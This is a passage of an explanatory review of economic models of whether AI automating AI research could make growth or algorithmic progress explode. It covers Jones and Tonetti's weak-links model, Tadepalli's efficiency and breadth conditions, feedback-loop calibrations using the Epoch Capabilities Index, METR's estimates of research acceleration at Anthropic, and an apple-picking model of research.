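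| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
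| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows a hypothetical case in which firms kept improving their machines but stopped giving them new tasks in 1950 for private business and agriculture, and in 1987 for the others. The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds, assuming that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first.

If these figures are right, private business would have gained very little from better machines on a fixed set of tasks, and most of its gains came from automating more tasks. But the figures depend heavily on the chatbot's judgement. If the true automation rate were half of what it reported, the lower bound on machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and turn negative in software. Machines could still have improved much faster than people, but this method could no longer establish that they had.

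The evidence that σ is below one is firmer. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a survey of many estimates of how easily machines replace workers across whole economies, and recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so σ itself should be lower still. The price of computing has fallen sharply since 2000, and the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, whereas it should have risen if σ were above one. However, none of this evidence comes from AI research.

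### An explosion that takes decades

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, ideas come from research, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Research uses a fixed share of the economy's output, so a machine that takes over a task in production also takes it over in research. Each new idea improves machines more than it improves people. As machines improve and wages rise, firms find it worthwhile to automate harder tasks. This raises output, which funds more research.

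The model has a slow version, in which machines improve as fast as they did in private business, and a fast version, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. In the March 2026 paper's slow version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. In the fast version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

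Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number they call Φ:

Φ = (λ/β) × [θ_L + θ_K × s_K/(1−s_K)]

θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which one percent more ideas improves people and machines, and s_K is machines' share of income. Above one, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one.

The first factor, returns to research (r), is only one third here. In the efficiency models, progress would fade at that value. Here, A measures ideas, and a 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines 4 to 10 percent more productive, so progress can accelerate despite the low r.

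The slow version is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. Its growth rate would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but only after far more than a century. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation of Φ based on the automation rate, which comes to about 1 when σ is 0.3. Raising σ to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, gives 1.3 and changes the long-run forecast from steady growth to explosion.

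The projections have also changed with each revision. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti used a single set of parameters, which already implied explosive growth and put output in 2060 at 19 percent above trend. By May, growth in the fast version reached 13 percent in 2040, according to Jones's (2026) slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In the version based on history, the paths for the next two decades have stayed slow across these revisions, so the long-run outcome is much less certain than the delay.

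Jones presented the argument to a wider audience in a summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article of the same title. Jones calls the unautomated tasks "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. An economist today has about 100 million times the computing power of one in the early 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that the vast majority of weak links would have to be automated before growth sped up much.

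The article applies this to products that AI might soon make free. If a group of tasks with a share s of total spending became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 infinite free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. The journal's managing editor reports in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) that the gain for all cognitive labour is 19 percent, assuming σ = 0.3 and a one-third share of the economy. At σ = 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The calculation omits new ideas and assumes that displaced workers stay idle instead of moving to the tasks that are still scarce. It is better read as the immediate effect of free cognitive labour than as a limit on its effect.

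Jones now has a financial interest in the subject. Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the article was already in proofs, according to the author note in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article. Jones went on leave from Stanford to become an Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026. In the article, Jones is much more cautious about growth than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could raise it to 10 to 15 percent a year.

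### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises two objections to the core of the model. The first is that researchers can target the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, one common stock of ideas raises productivity on every task, and no discovery changes which tasks are hard for machines. In reality, a machine would earn the most on the scarcest tasks, so firms have strong reason to concentrate their research there.

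This criticism of the equations is fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of the forecast. Firms in 1950 also had strong reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the measured rate of about 2 percent of remaining tasks a year already includes the results of those efforts. Coey's objection therefore also requires AI to make such targeted research more successful than it used to be.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that carry learning from one task to another. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match human workers at most economically important tasks by about 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy supply, and σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. The forecast is for growth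 of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is almost entirely about how fast α rises.

Coey's other objection is that AI improves itself. The model has only one kind of idea, so it cannot represent AI research speeding itself up ahead of everything else.

Aghion and colleagues considered this case in 2017. They split tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let AI improve its own cognitive ability, using the same kind of equation as the efficiency models. Cognitive ability can then become infinite in finite time, but if the economy also needs physical tasks, output can do the same only if superhuman intelligence raises physical productivity just as fast. The laws of nature may prevent that. Computers became about 100 billion times as fast between the 1940s and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits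 how much work they can get from heat. Aghion and colleagues add that AI might be much better than human researchers at finding new ideas without changing how many there are to find.

This is the economists' best answer, and it has held up as AI has improved. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent. Even 4.7 percent a year would double incomes in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth needs several things at once, including automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on the goods that machines make, and buyers for all the extra output.

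But the answer supports a forecast about the economy, and it allows for the possibility that AI itself may improve explosively. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia and rewiring an old building, neither of which AI research requires. Weak links can slow AI research only if they lie within it, and nobody can determine their number or their σ from the national accounts.

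The ceiling formula gives an idea of how much such links could matter. If AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and σ is 0.3, research effort can rise at most 27-fold, which at λ = 0.5 makes progress about 5 times as fast. At 99 percent, the limits are a 720-fold rise in effort and progress 27 times as fast. If humans always had to do the last few percent of tasks, the acceleration could not sustain itself, but AI could still speed up its own development several-fold before reaching that limit.

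## The view that efficiency and breadth must both improve

The ceiling on research effort rises whenever AI takes over tasks that only people could do. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if people always have to do some tasks, provided those tasks shrink fast enough as a share of the work. Tadepalli calculates the required speed in a model where a single technology level determines both how much AI does per unit of compute and how many tasks it can do. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires efficiency and breadth each to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and extra progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

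Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do no matter how much money is spent.

### One technology level with two effects

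Technology advances according to the same idea production function as before:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is an abstract index, and at A = 1 AI cannot do any research task. Two more equations connect A to the work that AI does. The share of tasks that only people can do is

1 − α = A^(−μ)

and the research labour that AI supplies is

X = X₀ A^η

X₀ is the labour that the developer's inference compute would supply at A = 1. Compute and the number of human researchers, L, stay fixed, so X grows only because each chip does more useful work.

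A 1 percent rise in the technology level, A, raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. If η is 1.2 and μ is 0.3, a tenfold rise in A makes each chip about 16 times as productive and halves that share.

Nobody can measure A directly, but the results don't depend on its scale, because replacing A with its square would change η, μ and β in the same proportion.

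Research effort, R, combines the tasks in the same way as the formula that gives the ceiling, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, between 0 and 1.

### How a developer divides the work

Tadepalli assumes that the developer assigns researchers and chips to get as much research effort from them as possible. Since tasks complement each other, extra labour helps most on the tasks that have the least of it.

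AI can only work on the automated tasks. If it does all of them alone, each gets X/α units of labour, and each human-only task gets L/(1−α). This is the best arrangement as long as the human-only tasks are the scarcer ones, which is true when

α ≤ α* = X/(L + X)

Above the threshold α*, AI labour is spread so thinly that the automated tasks get less of it than researchers could provide. The developer then moves some researchers back to those tasks until every task gets the same amount of labour, L + X. Research effort also equals L + X, which doesn't depend on α, so AI that can do still more tasks doesn't increase research effort.

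Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 9,000, which puts α* at 90 percent. With σ at 0.5, research effort is 3,600 when AI can do half the tasks, 9,000 when it can do 80 percent and 10,000 when it can do 90 percent. At 95 percent it is still 10,000, provided the developer moves 500 of its researchers to tasks that AI can do. If it left those tasks entirely to AI, research effort would be only about 9,700.

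Efficiency gains raise the threshold α*. If the same chips became ten times as productive, α* would rise to about 99 percent, and automating the next few tasks would be useful again.

Korinek and Suh had already proved the same result for a whole economy, with machines in place of AI labour. The threshold depends only on how much of each kind of labour there is, so it stays the same no matter how poorly tasks substitute for one another. In their economy, workers also stop being scarce at this threshold. In one example, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ at 0.2, wages fall by about 85 percent as automation rises from roughly 83 to 91 percent of tasks. For an AI developer, the equivalent point is where adding a human researcher helps no more than adding the same amount of AI labour.

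### Deriving the two conditions

Research effort has two upper limits. It cannot exceed total labour, L + X, and it cannot exceed the ceiling that would apply if AI labour were unlimited, L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Substituting the equations for X and α gives

R ≤ L + X₀ A^η

R ≤ L A^(μ/(1−σ))

As A rises, the fixed L in the first line becomes negligible, so the two limits grow in proportion to A^η and A^(μ/(1−σ)). Tadepalli proves that research effort eventually grows at the same rate as the slower limit.

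The proof uses the elasticity of R with respect to A. While people do only the human-only tasks, this elasticity is a weighted average of η and μ/(1−σ), minus a term for AI labour being spread more thinly. That term disappears as α approaches one. The weights reflect how much the automated and human-only tasks each limit research. In the long run, all the weight falls on whichever set of tasks improves more slowly.

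Let m be the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). The growth rate of technology is then eventually proportional to

A^(λm − β)

It rises with A only if λm is greater than β. Since m is the smaller exponent, both exponents have to pass this test. Dividing by β gives the two conditions:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

On a path of steady growth, the efficiency returns, r_E, equal the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The breadth returns, r_C (C for "capability", Tadepalli's word for breadth), likewise equal the number of times the ceiling doubles for each such doubling. If r* is the smaller of the two, each further one percent increase in technology eventually changes the growth rate by β(r* − 1) percent, so the growth rate stays constant if r* is exactly one.

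The efficiency condition is the same as in the models of fully automated research. If A measures efficiency itself, then η = 1 and r_E = λ/β.

The breadth condition has a close relative in the economists' task model. Aghion and colleagues took the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, θ, as given. In Tadepalli's model, this rate is μ g_A, so faster progress also brings faster automation. Putting it into their formula for steady growth, with λ at 1 and a constant number of researchers, gives

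g_A = r_C × g_A

This can hold for a positive growth rate only if r_C is exactly one. If r_C is greater than one, growth cannot settle at a constant rate, because each increase in growth brings enough new automation to support a larger increase.

σ affects only the breadth returns, but its effect on them is large. Halving the human-only share doubles the ceiling if σ is 0, quadruples it if σ is 0.5 and raises it 32-fold if σ is 0.8.

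### Why neither is enough alone

If efficiency improves quickly but the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, AI labour becomes so abundant that research effort sits just below the ceiling set by those tasks. In this version of Baumol's cost disease, which occurs inside an AI company, the ceiling rises too little to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas, so growth slows.

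Greater breadth alone can't sustain the growth rate either. If AI learns new tasks but never does any of them with less compute, X stays at X₀, and each new task takes chips away from the old ones. The developer with 1,000 researchers and AI labour worth 9,000 can never get more than 10,000 units of research effort, even if AI learns to do everything. Once effort reaches that limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to A^(−β), as it would for a human team of constant size. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's model, because only efficiency gains enlarge the automated workforce.

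This second failure depends on holding compute fixed. In the models of the whole economy, firms buy more machines as output grows. Similarly, a developer that could keep buying chips would need smaller gains in efficiency.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this wider setting. Its model has a technological feedback loop across several fields of research and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops outweighs diminishing returns, so a strong loop can compensate for a weak one. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The paper also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough,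 which agrees with Tadepalli's breadth condition. The disagreement about whether one strength can offset another comes largely from what each model allows to grow.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, reaches a similar result without any feedback loop. He considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and researchers. At the start, machines do half the tasks and take a third of the spending, and σ is 0.5.

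Research would go 2.25 times as fast if the machines became infinitely productive at their half of the tasks, or if they stayed as productive as they are but took over every task. If they became infinitely productive and also took over 90 percent of the human tasks, research would go 225 times as fast.

A tenfold acceleration would require machines to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines were. If they took over 60 percent, they would need to become about 100 times as productive, and if they took over 80 percent, about 10 times. Machines that are barely worth using bring no gain even if they take over every task, for much the same reason that automation past α* adds nothing.

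These figures describe only the immediate effect of a single improvement, not whether progress would keep accelerating. They show that both kinds of improvement are needed because research tasks are complementary, and that this doesn't depend on Tadepalli's particular equations for efficiency and breadth.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose λ and β are both 1, η is 1.2 and μ is 0.3. The efficiency returns are then 1.2 for any value of σ.

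If σ is 0.5, the breadth returns are 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The human-only tasks hold progress back, and in the long run each doubling of A takes 32 percent longer than the one before.

If σ is 0.8, the breadth returns are 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Both conditions now hold, and efficiency is the weaker of the two. In the long run each doubling of A takes 13 percent less time than the one before.

The returns to breadth rise above one when σ reaches 0.7 and above the returns to efficiency when σ reaches 0.75. Increasing σ between those values strengthens the long-run acceleration, but increasing it beyond 0.75 has no further effect.

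The table shows growth rates for both cases, starting from A = 1, as percentages of the initial rate. The figures come from Tadepalli's equations, with X₀ assumed equal to the human workforce.

| Technology level (A) | Human-only share of tasks | AI labour per human researcher | Growth rate if σ = 0.5 | Growth rate if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 16 | 37% | 63% |
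| 100 | 25% | 250 | 15% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 4,000 | 6% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 63,000 | 2.5% | 154% |

Even in the accelerating case, growth first falls by about 40 percent. AI starts with no more labour than the human staff, so spreading it over new tasks adds little until efficiency has risen enough. Growth returns to its original rate only after A has risen about 1,500-fold, when AI can do 89 percent of the tasks. If efficiency doubled yearly at the start, the recovery would take about 18 years.

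A developer whose AI can already do half the tasks starts further along, at A = 10. Its growth rate dips only slightly before it rises, and by the time AI can do 94 percent of the tasks, progress is about two and a half times as fast as at the start.

### Why better work counts as efficiency

In the model, AI either can or cannot do each task. Breadth measures how many tasks it can do, so any other improvement, including better work on those tasks, counts as efficiency. Eth and Davidson use a broader "capability" category, so they classify improvements differently.

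| Improvement in AI | Tadepalli | Eth and Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the same code with half the compute | Efficiency | Efficiency |
| Writes better code with the same compute | Efficiency | Capability |
| Becomes able to design experiments | Breadth | Capability |
| Surpasses the best people at designing experiments | Efficiency | Capability |

Eth and Davidson's definition is closer to how most people talk about AI. But an increase in "capability" as they define it could raise either of Tadepalli's ratios, so we could not tell from it which condition was closer to being met.

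The difference can involve large amounts of progress. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold improvement in software might bring 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much more capable. More copies and faster thinking account for a factor of only 4,000, and the rest goes into making each researcher more capable. If AI could already do every task involved, Tadepalli would count the whole million-fold gain as efficiency.

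This boundary brings back part of the problem the model was supposed to solve, because enough weak work within a single task still adds up to strong work. Tadepalli acknowledges this and argues that the assumption is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. That seems right for fixing bugs, where ten mediocre attempts may well include one that works. The argument is much less convincing for choosing a research direction, because someone still has to recognise the best of ten proposals.

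The boundary also makes efficiency harder to measure. Researchers usually measure it as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. If the newest AI systems also do better work than that score requires, this measure leaves out some of what counts as efficiency in the growth model.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Tadepalli treats μ and η as constants. With μ at 0.3, AI needs the same tenfold rise in A to go from 50 to 75 percent of tasks as to go from 98 to 99 percent. The last tasks could easily be harder to automate than a constant μ implies, or a single breakthrough could automate many of them at once.

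Tadepalli's data give some reason to doubt that μ is constant. Tadepalli estimates μ from the distribution of task lengths, and μ is constant only if one exponent describes the whole range of long tasks. The fitted exponent is 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour and 1.31 for tasks longer than four hours. If this difference is real, breadth will improve faster as AI moves on to longer tasks, but the higher figure comes from only 15 tasks.

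The condition that limits progress could also change over time. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines quickly take over a large group of tasks, leaving a long series of harder ones. Labour stops being scarce during this burst of automation, but becomes scarce again once the stock of machines has caught up. In AI research, a similar burst could push α past the threshold. Efficiency would then limit progress until the remaining human tasks became the bottleneck again.

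Constant elasticities are also the reason every self-sustaining acceleration in this model leads to infinite technology in finite time. Ord's counterexample, dA/dt = A log A, does not meet Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion, because each additional 1% increase in A raises A's growth rate by a smaller percentage than the last. The two conditions therefore test for the most extreme kind of acceleration. If the true equations have another form, Ord's kind could still occur when the conditions are not met.

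Another questionable assumption is that the human-only share never reaches zero. According to Chan and colleagues, some experts think AI could fully automate its own research within the next few years. If that happened, breadth returns above one would no longer be necessary, and the efficiency condition alone would determine whether progress accelerated. Tadepalli accepts that full automation would require a different model.

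Korinek and Suh point out that society may choose to keep some work human, such as that of judges or priests. An AI company might similarly insist that a person approve every large training run. If people kept a fixed share of the tasks, however small, the breadth returns would eventually fall to zero and the acceleration would end. If σ is high, though, this limit might not matter for a long time.

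The model may also overstate how much people can get done on the tasks AI can't do. When AI can do 94 percent of the tasks, the whole human staff works on the other 6 percent, with 16 times as many people on each task as at the start. In the model, they get 16 times as much done on each task. But on a task such as deciding what the company should work on next, 16 times as many people probably won't do 16 times as well. The duplication parameter, λ, applies to research effort as a whole and doesn't capture crowding within a task. With such crowding, the ceiling would rise more slowly than A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the true breadth returns would be lower.

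Superhuman research taste would push in the other direction. In the model, AI that chose experiments far better than any person would only be more efficient at that one kind of task, and the remaining human tasks would limit its value. But better judgement might make all research more productive, including the human part, because nobody would waste time on poor experiments. We could represent this by letting δ rise by τ percent for each one percent of technology. Progress would then accelerate in the long run if

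λm + τ > β

In the example where σ is 0.5 and progress fades, any τ above 0.4 would reverse the result. Nobody has measured τ. The AI Futures Project's forecast attributes much of the expected speed-up to better research judgement, so it implicitly assumes that τ has a large effect.

Both conditions describe what happens as A becomes very large, so they can be misleading about the near future. In the accelerating example, the growth rate fell before it rose. It can also rise before it falls. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and never learns another, so the breadth returns are zero. If λ and β are 1, σ is 0.5 and the efficiency returns are 2, progress would accelerate from the point where AI labour equals the human workforce until it is 81 times as large, and the growth rate would rise 2.8-fold. Growth would then slow, but it would not return to its starting rate until AI labour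 was about 2,300 times the human workforce.

A developer in that position would fail Tadepalli's test, but its efficiency would still grow more than a thousandfold at or above the original pace. How soon progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on how many tasks AI can do today and how much labour it supplies, neither of which appears in r_E or r_C.

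## The view that the strength of feedback should be measured directly

The ceiling on research effort and Tadepalli's two conditions both depend on an equation for how human and AI labour combine. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone can write that equation yet, because it depends on how AI systems differ from people and on how much extra intelligence is worth in research. They leave the equation unspecified and instead ask how strongly each step of the feedback loop responds to the step before. They conclude from the data available in September 2026 that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

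### Multiplying around the loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. In this model, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Let k be the percentage by which capabilities rise when A rises by one percent, and u the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by one percent. A one percent rise in A then adds uk percent to research effort. As in the models of fully automated research, growth accelerates if this effect, multiplied by returns to research, r, exceeds one:

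r × u × k > 1

The whole product is the strength of the loop.

The earlier models assume a value for uk, which is 1 in Chan and colleagues and about 2 in Davidson and Houlden. Measuring u and k replaces this assumption. It also doesn't require AI to be able to do every task, because u is low if people still hold back most of the work.

A measured value may not last, since a shortage of people, data or experiment compute could later lower u or k. It also doesn't show how long one pass through the loop takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, much like Ord's generation time. Cunningham and colleagues also describe loops in which AI revenue pays for more compute, but leave these slower loops out of their calibration.

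### A calibration with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring the strength of the feedback loop requires a scale for AI capabilities. A single test is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between models that fail nearly all of it or between models that pass nearly all of it. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale.

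The size of a point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the result. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, better algorithms would bring twice as many points, but each would add half as much to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate k from the relation between training compute and index scores. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per log unit, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With these values, the loop sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

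When r is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. A doubling brings 4.5 points, so to meet the condition, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

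Nobody has measured u, so they make a rough estimate from the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or 0.087 in logarithms, so the strength of the loop is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then increase research effort by only 48 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold rise over the same 16 points.

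A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose more chips and staff raise the index by one point. At a strength of 0.5, the better AI then finds algorithms worth another half point, which lead to another quarter point, and so on, for a total of two points. A loop of constant strength s makes long-run progress 1/(1−s) times as fast as without the loop, provided the other inputs keep growing as before.

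| Uplift over 16 points | Rise in research effort per point | Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8-fold | 13% | 0.84 | 6 times |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.01 | Keeps accelerating |

Whether the loop already sustains itself also depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, rises tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and a fourfold uplift is enough to pass it. Faster growth in research effort would lower r again. We therefore cannot use this calibration to rule out that the loop already sustains itself, even setting aside the quality of the uplift figure.

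### How much AI speeds up researchers

The fourfold figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with the model. It is an average of employees' self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

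People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the question wording was a problem, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even an accurate answer would measure staff productivity, which overstates the gain in research effort because staff are only one of the inputs to research. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If their share of research inputs is similar, making them four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 percent, and the estimated strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

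Company records don't rely on self-assessment, but they too can show more activity without as much progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that this increase implies a much smaller gain in research, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind the calculation. When code takes less effort to write, developers write more of it for ideas that were previously not worth testing, so the average line adds less.

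Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses a measure that gives less weight to volume. It counts the working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged code representing a very high level of effort. The share of such days rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in the year to mid-2026.

OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI found AI labour much more worth using than before, but not how much research that labour produced. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as the amount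 of code or the number of experiments, and that people still choose which ideas to pursue.

Claude's judgement is improving too. Researchers at Anthropic compared decisions made during AI research by Claude and by human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

The best recent evidence comes from measuring the pace of progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold increase in pace on Anthropic's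 version of the capabilities index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

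If the feedback loop had no effect before October 2025 and progress has now settled at twice its former pace, the strength of the loop is about 0.5. That is close to the calibration's figure of 0.56, which comes from different evidence, the staff survey. A 1.4-fold increase in pace would imply a strength of 0.29, and a threefold increase 0.67. The true strength could be higher if the gains from the latest models have not yet fully fed back into progress.

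All these values are below one, but the pace of progress is a better guide to how much AI helps now than to how much the next improvement will add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

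The feedback loop depends on AI that is good at AI research, which may be quite different from AI that is good at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues use "narrow capabilities" for the abilities that improve algorithms and "broad capabilities" for those that raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they must keep benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose AI becomes superhuman at making training more efficient, but progress in nursing or management depends on data that nobody has collected. Each further algorithmic improvement would then help less with those jobs, and broad capabilities might not accelerate even though algorithmic progress did.

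Narrow acceleration would probably be strongest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research need not quickly bring superintelligence in every field, partly because companies have increasingly trained their models specifically for coding and AI research. But a narrow system could also discover a general method, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and the gains would then spread to other fields.

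The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold improvement. A further tenfold gain brings the total to 50.5, but no gain in that process alone can reduce it below 50. Making the improved process one percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by half a percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent after the first tenfold gain.

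Progress would therefore speed up for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If low-level code already uses 50 percent of the chips' capacity, it can improve at most twofold. AI might help most with work that gives quick feedback, such as making inference cheaper, and less with new model designs, which researchers can judge only after expensive training runs. The measured strength of the loop could thus rise above one during a short period of rapid progress, but this would be weak evidence about the following year.

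### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give another reason why AI's contributions might come in jumps. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, whereas a robot works faster or more cheaply but can reach only the low ones. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and H and M are the amounts of searching that people and robots have done, the apples left on the tree are

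h exp(−H − M) + (1 − h) exp(−H)

As the robot keeps searching, the first term goes to zero, leaving only the second, (1 − h) exp(−H), which doesn't depend on M. People alone would have the same amount left after an extra ln(1/(1−h)) units of searching. A robot that can reach half the apples is therefore worth at most 0.7 units of human effort, and one that can reach 90 percent is worth at most 2.3.

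A developer should therefore use the robot first and then go back to people. If the robot can reach half the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person does, the developer should switch once the robot has picked eight ninths of the apples it can reach. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before, but with more apples already picked. Each new AI model therefore gives progress a one-time jump, whereas in the standard models better AI speeds up research permanently.

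This also changes what AI's time horizon means. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that, in March 2026, AI agents could improve the best existing algorithms as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the agents a second time would not add another week's or month's worth of progress, because they had already made the easy improvements.

Several examples fit this picture. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people invented a new training method in October 2024 that cut the time by 21 percent. AI-assisted changes each saved about 1 percent, mostly by applying standard programming techniques. In a March 2026 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements but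 did not consider them groundbreaking.

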